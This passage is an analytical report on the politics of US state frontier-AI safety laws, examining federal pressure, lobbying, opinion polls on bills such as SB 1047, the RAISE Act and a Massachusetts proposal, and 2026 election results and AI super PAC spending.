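Federal pressure has worked mainly on Republicans. The White House can put more pressure on legislators in the president's own party than on Democrats such as Governors Hochul and Pritzker, who signed frontier laws after the executive order. But the pressure has limits even among Republicans. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials who had pressed legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills, Axios reported.

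The effect of money is hard to separate from that of party loyalty. The executive order threatens some broadband funds, which legislators might reasonably worry about losing. But Schultz, Cullimore and McKell gave other reasons for the opposition to HB 286, and Yager described a phone call but no threat to Tennessee's funding.

The clearest account of lobbying comes from Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont. She told AP that 166 of the state's 482 registered lobbyists, about a third, had weighed in on her data privacy bill, which the governor vetoed. The bill concerned privacy, not frontier AI, and the figure doesn't show how many lobbyists opposed it or whether they changed the governor's mind. Still, it gives an idea of the imbalance between lobbyists and state legislators, many of whom, like Priestley, have a separate full-time job.

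Short sessions probably matter less than they appear to. HB 286 reached the House floor 16 days after its introduction, then stayed there for almost four weeks. HB 438 went from a House committee to a final Senate vote in less time than that, so Utah's legislature had time to vote on HB 286 if its leaders had wanted to. The short session did make delay more effective, because leaders who disliked the bill only had to wait until 6 March. In a two-year session they might have had to wait much longer, though bills can also stall in a full-time legislature, as happened in Michigan.

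California, New York and Illinois have long sessions and Democratic majorities, while Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee have part-time legislatures that Republicans dominate. With so few cases, comparing these states cannot show how much of the difference in outcomes comes from the calendar and how much from party politics.

No frontier bill is known to have failed because its drafters didn't understand the technology. A lack of expert staff can produce bad drafting, and Virginia's research commission found such a shortage there, but legislators can copy a tested text, as Fiefia mostly did. The shortage may do more harm after a bill passes, when an agency has to read risk summaries and decide whether an incident was reportable.

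The fear that a state will drive out AI companies by acting alone rests almost entirely on predictions. Senator Daniel McCay, Fiefia's opponent in the Republican primary, told AP that HB 286 "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business", but he did not name a company that would have left. Most large developers are in California, which already has similar rules, and a start-up below the revenue threshold would have been exempt from the heaviest duties. The worry made more sense in 2024, when California was deciding whether to be the first state with such a law, than for a state considering much the same text two years later.

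## What opinion polls show about support for these laws

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want stricter rules for AI companies, in polls by campaigners for regulation, news organisations and universities alike. The size of the majority depends heavily on the question. When a business group worded the question in 2024, more respondents opposed a frontier-AI bill than supported it.

Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. An opt-in web panel is made up of people who volunteered to take surveys. A voter-file poll draws names at random from the official list of registered voters, and a probability panel recruits members at random from the whole population. Random selection makes an unrepresentative sample less likely, though many of the people selected never answer. With any of these methods, pollsters usually weight the answers, counting some people's more heavily so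 that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education.

### Polls on named state bills

Polls on SB 1047 show the clearest contrast in wording. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates oversight of AI, gave California voters a summary of the bill in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The summary mentioned safety tests and liability for developers that caused catastrophic harm without taking "appropriate precautions", and then presented arguments from both sides. Of these voters, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

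A month later the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll by the firm Bold Decision with a very different result. It found that 28% of respondents supported SB 1047 and 46% opposed it. The question, given in full in Rosenblatt (2024), *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, included arguments against the bill but none for it. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs. They then read that SB 1047 could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive companies away.

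The reference to small companies was misleading, because the bill's main threshold was a training cost of more than $100 million per model. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Even after such a one-sided introduction, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill, and 26% were neutral.

In September 2024, the AI Policy Institute ran a better test by writing a poll jointly with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The poll report, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, gives 62% support and 25% opposition after respondents were given a summary of both sides' arguments. That is close to the result of the institute's own July poll, so its earlier wording probably had not inflated support much.

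In the joint poll, 54% of respondents also said they agreed more with the arguments of the bill's supporters, while 28% sided with its opponents. The split narrowed to 48% to 33% in a version of the question that named prominent people on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it. Agreement with the supporters dropped from 61% to 50% among Democrats but hardly changed among Republicans. Some Democrats were probably following Pelosi, a leader of their party. But the arguments also differed between the two versions, so the poll cannot isolate the effect of the names.

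Polls on the later bills found more support, but their questions were less balanced or not on record. *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul's Approval Surges* (Shelter, 2025) gives percentages for the New York bill but not the question asked. Shelter runs the polling firm, Beacon Research, and published the article as sponsored content without naming a client. He described the bill as making companies test for catastrophic risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. The final version dropped the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, so the 84% does not measure support for the law as enacted.

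In Massachusetts, Anthropic sponsored the MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026). The poll asked about a proposal to make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and face penalties. The poll listed the harms the proposal was meant to prevent but no costs or objections.

| Bill | Sponsor | Date | Sample and method | Opposing case in the question | Support | Oppose |
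|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | AI Policy Institute | July 2024 | California voters | Yes | 59% | 20% |
| SB 1047 | California Chamber of Commerce (Rosenblatt) | 9–12 August 2024 | 1,005 likely voters, online | Yes, with no case in favour | 28% | 46% |
| SB 1047 | AI Policy Institute, with Ball | 13–14 September 2024 | 1,018 likely voters, web panels | Yes | 62% | 25% |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Not named (Shelter) | 15–20 May 2025 | 1,002 registered voters, online | Not published in the article | 84% | 8% |
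| Massachusetts proposal | Anthropic (MassINC Polling Group) | 23 June–1 July 2026 | 1,264 registered voters from the voter file; phone, text and online | No | 75% | 13% |

The order of the Massachusetts questions may have raised support for the proposal, because shortly beforehand respondents were asked how likely unregulated AI was to enable chemical, biological or nuclear harm. Support was 16 points lower when the poll asked respondents to choose between two approaches. In that question, 59% chose government oversight of companies whose models "create serious risks", and 23% chose having companies ensure safety "without government interference".

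MassINC Polling Group also asked about nine specific duties. Support ranged from 77% for penalties of up to $1 million per violation to 91% for reporting urgent dangers within 24 hours. GBH, a Boston broadcaster, put average support for the nine at 56%, but the published figures average about 86%. The 56% figure matches the share who *strongly* supported the penalties.

### Polls on types of rule

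Polls that don't name a bill usually ask about a general approach. The most detailed is a national poll of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute conducted on opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. In its best-known result, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the text of that question. Under the first option, developers would face no additional rules and users would be solely responsible for illegal activity. Under the second, developers would have to adopt safety measures, including ones "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the poll, claims that the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but this question mentioned no drawback of the second option.

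The same poll asked about federal oversight in seven other ways. The first five rows of the table are choices between two approaches, and the last three are questions about whether people support or oppose a single policy.

| Policy | Opposing case in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails, not "no regulation" | None | 78% | 8% |
| More safety review, not more focus on opportunity | Need to innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
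| Formal review like that for new drugs, not light-touch oversight | Red tape and slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, not voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, not company-led ones | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
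| Government testing for national security risks | Too much influence over private companies, slower AI development | 59% | 23% |

Support averages 66% on the six questions that included an opposing argument and about 72% on the two that did not. The alternative offered probably matters too. Required review did 13 points worse against voluntary review than guardrails did against no regulation, even though the review question included no arguments. Few people want no rules, but about a fifth to a quarter are content with a milder approach such as voluntary review.

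Support for a ban in the poll depended on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose guardrails. The first result therefore doesn't show that most voters prefer a ban to other forms of regulation.

The eight questions differ in policy as well as wording, so the 19-point range across them does not measure the effect of wording alone. A split-sample experiment would isolate that effect by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same policy. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that the poll used such experiments for several topics. However, the published results list no reduced sample for any of the eight questions, so every respondent appears to have answered all of them.

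Organisations that don't campaign for AI regulation have also found large majorities for it. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) asked Californians about a duty close to those in SB 53, shortly before the bill became law. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, that asked voters to rank protecting the public against promoting innovation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, asked whether government had done too little or too much. A Gallup survey explicitly mentioned a drawback, slower development of AI. Its figures appear in *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

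| Sponsor | Date | Sample and method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie California (Klaus and colleagues) | 27 June–24 July 2025 | 1,601 California adults, YouGov panel | Government should require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and provide a detailed plan to prevent harm | 77% agree |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (Public Citizen) | Published September 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% agree |
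| Fox News (Balara) | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters from a voter file; phone and text | Protect the public interest or promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 US adults, probability panel | Government has done too little, about the right amount or too much to regulate AI | 68%, 22%, 8% |

Annenberg's question is probably the fairest of these because it offers answers on both sides and a middle option, and mentions no danger. It is also the least specific, so someone who answers "too little" may be thinking of fake videos or children's chatbots and have no view on frontier developers. Gallup acknowledges a similar limit in its own survey, which did not explore which rules people wanted to keep.

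Most voters still seem to support regulation when they hear the argument that it would help China. A majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In another poll, about eight in ten voters wanted careful development, and two in ten wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

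### Who should regulate

Few people want states to lead on AI regulation, but more oppose blocking state laws than support it. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure. A year earlier, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found 59% of voters against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, found that opponents of preemption outnumbered supporters by about three to one during the attempt to add it to the defence bill.

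These answers are compatible, because people can want Congress to lead and still want their state to act in the meantime. Half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents in June 2026 chose exactly that position. The poll offered three options:

- States may regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation: 50%.
- States may set their own rules: 20%.
- States may not regulate AI: 16%.

Another 14% were unsure. The institute adds the first two figures and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could just as fairly add the first and third and claim that 66% want states to stop regulating once Congress acts. The first option does not specify whether existing state laws would survive a federal one. The poll shows that preemption without a federal law is unpopular, but not whether voters would prefer a federal law that lets states set stricter rules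 or one that doesn't.

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, polled the districts of the federal bill's two main sponsors. In Obernolte's California district, 56% of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic risk, and in Trahan's Massachusetts district, 63% opposed weakening such laws (*Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws*, 2026).

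The word "weaken" reflects the group's own view, and its opponents would have asked about replacing several state laws with one national standard. The Massachusetts result has a further problem, because the state had no law on catastrophic risk to weaken. The interviews also took place in May, before the sponsors published their draft on 4 June, so respondents were judging a description of the bill, not its text.

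| Sponsor | Date | Sample and method | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce (Rosenblatt) | August 2024 | 1,005 California likely voters, online | AI safety is best addressed at federal or state level | Federal 51%, state 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, with Ball | September 2024 | 1,018 California likely voters, web panels | California should lead if Congress is inactive, or only the federal government should regulate | State lead 47%, federal only 34% |
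| Common Sense Media | 2025 | 1,022 voters | Ten-year bar on state AI regulation | 59% oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 US adults, probability panel | Federal or state governments should take the lead | Federal 52%, state 15% |
| Tech Oversight Project | 14–15 May 2026 | 866 likely voters, California's 23rd district | Weakening California's catastrophic-risk laws | 56% oppose |
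| Tech Oversight Project | 19–20 May 2026 | 637 likely voters, Massachusetts' 3rd district | Weakening existing catastrophic-risk laws | 63% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters, opt-in web panels | States may regulate until Congress acts, may set their own rules, or may not regulate | 50%, 20%, 16% |
| Anthropic (MassINC Polling Group) | 23 June–1 July 2026 | 1,264 Massachusetts registered voters, voter file | Massachusetts should lead or wait for the federal government | Lead 66%, wait 21% |

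The polls in the table differ in both the people surveyed and the alternatives offered, and support for state action is highest when the alternative is delay. Annenberg asked who should lead, which makes the federal government sound like the natural choice for a national technology. MassINC Polling Group asked whether the state should lead or wait, and waiting sounds passive. It then asked those who preferred to wait what Massachusetts should do if Congress failed to act, and 47% of them still did not want state rules. They make up only about 10% of all voters in the poll.

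Mentioning children has a large effect, especially on Republicans. In the Common Sense Media poll, 50% of Republicans opposed the moratorium, but 68% agreed that Congress should not prohibit state AI and technology rules when the statement added that a prohibition could roll back protections for children and teenagers. This is a reason for caution about preemption polls in general, because much of the opposition may concern chatbots and social media, which the frontier laws barely touch.

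### Differences between the parties

Democrats and Republicans are closer on AI than on most questions about regulation. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, the parties took opposite sides on regulating business in general, with Democrats split 65% to 27% and Republicans 61% to 25% the other way. On regulating AI they took the same side, Democrats by 71% to 20% and Republicans by 62% to 24%.

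*The AI Safety Majority* calls partisan differences on AI "negligible", which is fair for only some questions. Mandatory guardrails had the support of 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. The report gives 11 points, on export controls, as the widest partisan gap in the poll, but the institute's own toplines show a 17-point gap, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferring a temporary ban to no regulation. In the summer of 2026, Annenberg found a 22-point gap, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thinking government had done too little.

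The gap between Democratic and Republican support varies a lot from bill to bill. In July 2024, 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans supported SB 1047. Shelter reports a much smaller gap on RAISE, 87% to 82%. The polls used different questions in different states, so the comparison doesn't show that Republicans became more favourable between the two polls.

Which party holds power in Washington probably affects support too. Federal testing for national security risks was more popular with Republicans (65%) than with Democrats (56%) in June 2026, when a Republican administration would have run the tests. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 67%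 of respondents had low confidence in the government to regulate AI and 59% had low confidence in companies to use it responsibly.

Annenberg's winter survey found no sign that this distrust makes Democrats favour state regulation. In each party, 15% wanted states to take the lead, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government. Perhaps people answer such questions with an ideal government in mind rather than the current one.

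### How much weight the answers can bear

Many of these polls, including the AI Policy Institute's, use opt-in panels, which is a weakness because people who join them may have unusual views about technology. The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, but that covers only chance variation, not this possible bias. As a check, the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, with similar results. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the check could have missed a bias that both panels share. The Fox News, MassINC and Annenberg polls are more reassuring because they selected people at random and also found clear majorities for regulation.

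Agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they read, is a bigger concern for the highest figures. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The question offered no alternative and mentioned no downside, such as the possible effect on a hospital that relied on the system. Another statement combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. Eighty-four percent agreed, but anyone who accepted only one claim could not answer accurately.

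Agreement bias cannot fully explain the support for these laws, though. The Massachusetts poll also asked about a state fund to support AI companies and research, which only 50% supported and 31% opposed. The same respondents were much more likely to support safety duties, so they were not simply approving every proposal.

Most respondents know little about the bills. In Massachusetts, 81% had heard "not very much" or nothing about lawmakers' efforts to write AI safety rules. They formed an opinion from the description in the question, and a different description might have led to a different opinion. Some polls also ask about details on which few voters probably had a settled view. For example, the AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* claims that voters rejected changes to the bill such as ending its planned "Frontier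 Model Division".

General attitudes are more stable. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean perfect prediction. This suggests that people have real opinions but hold them loosely. The share who thought government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance, while opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%.

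People also worry less about catastrophes than one might expect from polls on catastrophic-risk bills. Among Massachusetts voters who were more concerned than excited about AI, 32% named jobs and the economy in an open-ended question, while only 15% named misuse or abuse of power, a category that included AI taking over. In California, Klaus and colleagues found that 72% counted privacy among their biggest worries and 38% counted chemical, biological or radiological weapons. However, 56% chose loss of human control, which the frontier laws also cover.

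The polls are least useful to a legislator drafting the most disputed clauses of a bill. The nine duties in the Massachusetts poll did not include an independent audit. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products, but the Illinois audit checks a company's compliance and need not test a model. The 65% support for required government review before release suggests that many voters would accept more than the enacted laws require. However, that question did not mention how long a review would take or what the state could do if a model failed.

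None of these results shows how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. Balara reports that 77% of respondents considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but they did not have to rank it against health care or the cost of living. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without giving AI more weight in their own vote.

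## Whether public support turns into votes

Someone can tell a pollster that AI companies need stricter rules and still vote for a candidate who opposes them, because that person is also voting on every other issue. The 2026 elections give some evidence of whether support for AI regulation affects how people vote. Three legislators who wrote frontier-AI bills ran for higher office and two won, while two rival political networks with money from the AI industry spent more than $100 million.

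### The bills' authors as candidates

| Author and bill | Contest | Result | Spending by AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, RAISE Act | Democratic primary, New York's 12th congressional district, 23 June | Lost to Micah Lasher, about 39% to 35% | More than $8.1 million against him, about $15 million for him |
| Scott Wiener, SB 1047 and SB 53 | General election, California's 11th congressional district, 3 November | Beat Connie Chan, about 55% to 44% with 57% of votes counted | $3 million to a committee supporting him |
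| Doug Fiefia, Utah HB 286 | Republican primary, Utah Senate District 18, 23 June | Beat Sen. Dan McCay, 69.5% to 30.5% | No published figure |

Bores' race was the most expensive House primary of the cycle, with more than $40 million in outside money, Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Much of that money came from super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent against Bores. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, spent nearly twice as much for him. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

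The result was not a clear defeat for AI regulation. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that Lasher was always the favourite. He had been Governor Hochul's policy director, and she and the district's long-serving congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind his campaign, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. The network's ads attacked Bores over his past job at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and over his support from rival AI groups. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation.

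Wiener won although Nancy Pelosi, who held the seat, had endorsed Chan, a fellow Democrat. Chan conceded the day after the election but expected the margin to narrow, according to Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). The $3 million came from Public First, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which cites TechCrunch. In his victory statement, Wiener listed AI after housing, health care and energy. The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms* describes Israel as a central topic of the race. Wiener's campaign also launched a chatbot that parodied Chan and withdrew it five days later after criticism from Pelosi and others, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Scott Wiener Wins San Francisco Congressional Seat From Nancy Pelosi*.

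Fiefia had the largest win, but the evidence about why he won is the most limited. Broadband Breakfast gives the vote shares but does not report what the campaigns spent or how many voters knew about HB 286. McCay had criticised the bill in the national press, and the White House had opposed it, so Republican primary voters had at least some chance to hold it against Fiefia. Most of them voted for him, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI.

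In all three contests the main rivals belonged to the same party, so party loyalty cannot explain the results. The races show that a legislator from either party can write a frontier-AI bill and still win higher office, but three are too few to separate a bill's effect on the vote from the effects of endorsements, local issues and the candidates themselves.

### The money on each side

Published totals for AI spending vary because they count different things. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July, however, the network's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million and spent $24.7 million, according to a tracker run by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed. The larger figure also covers affiliated groups, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates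 Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes it as money committed. Some of that money did not arrive, because Brockman, who had already contributed $25 million, backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

The estimates of spending differ too. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News, and about $10 million on general-election races, according to Stan. NDTV Profit puts the network's total at $54 million or more. State races may account for part of the difference, since the network also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. Public First says it spent more than $63 million. The tracker's total for all AI super PACs is $79 million, but it covers only House and Senate races.

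Federal filings also leave some donors hidden. According to NOTUS, Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, can run ads about a candidate's record on AI without naming its donors, as long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for". Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

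Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network but stipulated that the money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network.

None of these totals shows how much money went into state elections, which matter most for state laws because state legislators write and vote on these bills. Groups on both sides also spent in those elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

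### Why win rates mislead

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 (85%) won, according to NDTV Profit, with two races still undecided at the time. Ten of Public First's 17 (59%) won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance should expect about 43 wins even if its money changes no votes.

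White's *Election results* gives a better measure of the spenders' success, although her figures combine AI money with money from the cryptocurrency industry. In the primaries for 88 seats, the spenders got the result they wanted in 80, or 91%. Only 72% of their money was on the winning side, because some of the contests they lost were expensive and many they won were cheap.

The closest races are more informative than the totals, but the AI networks mostly avoided them. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Sataua's figures, from the morning after the election, cover five such races.

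| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million | None | Annie Andrews (D), 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Nebraska, Senate | None | Pete Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | None | Sam Forstag (D), 51.5% to 45.7% |
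| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | None | Don Davis (D), 50.1% to 46.8% |

The Democrat won all four races that had a Democratic candidate, whichever network was involved. In Florida, the industry's candidate beat the one backed by safety advocates. In South Carolina, the industry's candidate lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points. A national swing to the Democrats is enough to explain all four results, even if AI spending had no effect. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, nevertheless called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

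A winning candidate may also disappoint the group that paid for the ads. Donalds supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Backing safe candidates can still make sense because it may buy access to people who will vote on AI bills, but election results don't measure that access.

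### How much AI mattered to voters

Surveys of voters' priorities seem to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, said that only 1% of voters in its post-election survey chose AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an exit poll, more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

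Both findings can be right, because a voter may weigh several major factors but have only one main reason for their choice, and because the CBS question was about data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, rather than AI as a whole. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. This fits the idea that people want regulation but don't choose a candidate because of it.

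Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, whose party leader was promoting data centres. The issue evidently did not outweigh party loyalty for most of them.

Opposition to data centres may have moved some voters. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers, describes an August poll of 1,000 adults. Opponents of local data centres preferred Democratic to Republican House candidates by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The link may not be causal, because people who had already decided to vote Democratic may then have adopted the party's view of data centres. The poll also measured voting intentions more than two months before the election.

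Voters had a more direct say in local ballot measures, and the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Some measures were in California, but they concerned construction, not the duties of frontier developers.

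These votes show that opposition to AI projects can win easily when it is the only question on the ballot. Such votes are probably held where a data centre is already controversial, so the 40 wins exaggerate national opposition. They are also weak evidence about frontier laws. When asked for their reasons in the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Voters would notice if a data centre raised their electricity bills next month, but they would not notice a missing safety framework.

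### Weak majorities and determined opponents

A popular law can lose to a small, well-funded opposition because the opponents care more. Most supporters of a frontier-AI law would gain only a slightly lower chance of a rare disaster, so few follow the bill or change their vote over it. An AI investor may have billions of dollars at stake and can pay for lobbyists and advertising year after year.

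Suppose a legislator has 100,000 voters, of whom 75% support a frontier law and 15% oppose it. If 1% of each group vote on that issue alone, she gains 750 votes by backing the law and loses 150, a net gain of 600. An opposing group then runs ads about her old job, which lose her 2% of all voters, or 2,000 votes. Supporting a popular law has left her 1,400 votes worse off. Other legislators who see this may drop their own bills before any group spends money against them.

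Transformer suggests that Leading the Future was trying something like this with Bores. The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers. His defeat and the low priority respondents gave AI in Cygnal's survey are consistent with the theory.

But one of its conditions was missing in New York, because supporters of regulation were well funded too. Public First could outspend Leading the Future there partly because the AI industry is divided. The attack may also have brought Bores more attention, and he told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

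Leading the Future then became more cautious. According to Stan, it kept mostly to safe seats in the general election and ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent. Stan also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future's super PAC, said he would not give again. Even Brown won a Senate seat in November, after making data centres a central part of his campaign.

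The theory is harder to test on legislators who never introduce a bill, since their inaction leaves no record. After the election, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would fear opposing voters on AI more than they feared pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. That may prove true of data centres, where the ballot measures are a clear warning, but no legislator has yet been punished in a comparable vote for opposing a frontier-safety law.

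In Congress, opponents also have an easier task than supporters, because a bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. Most state legislatures have no such rule, so weak public support can be enough to pass a frontier law there if the governor and the legislature's leaders don't object.
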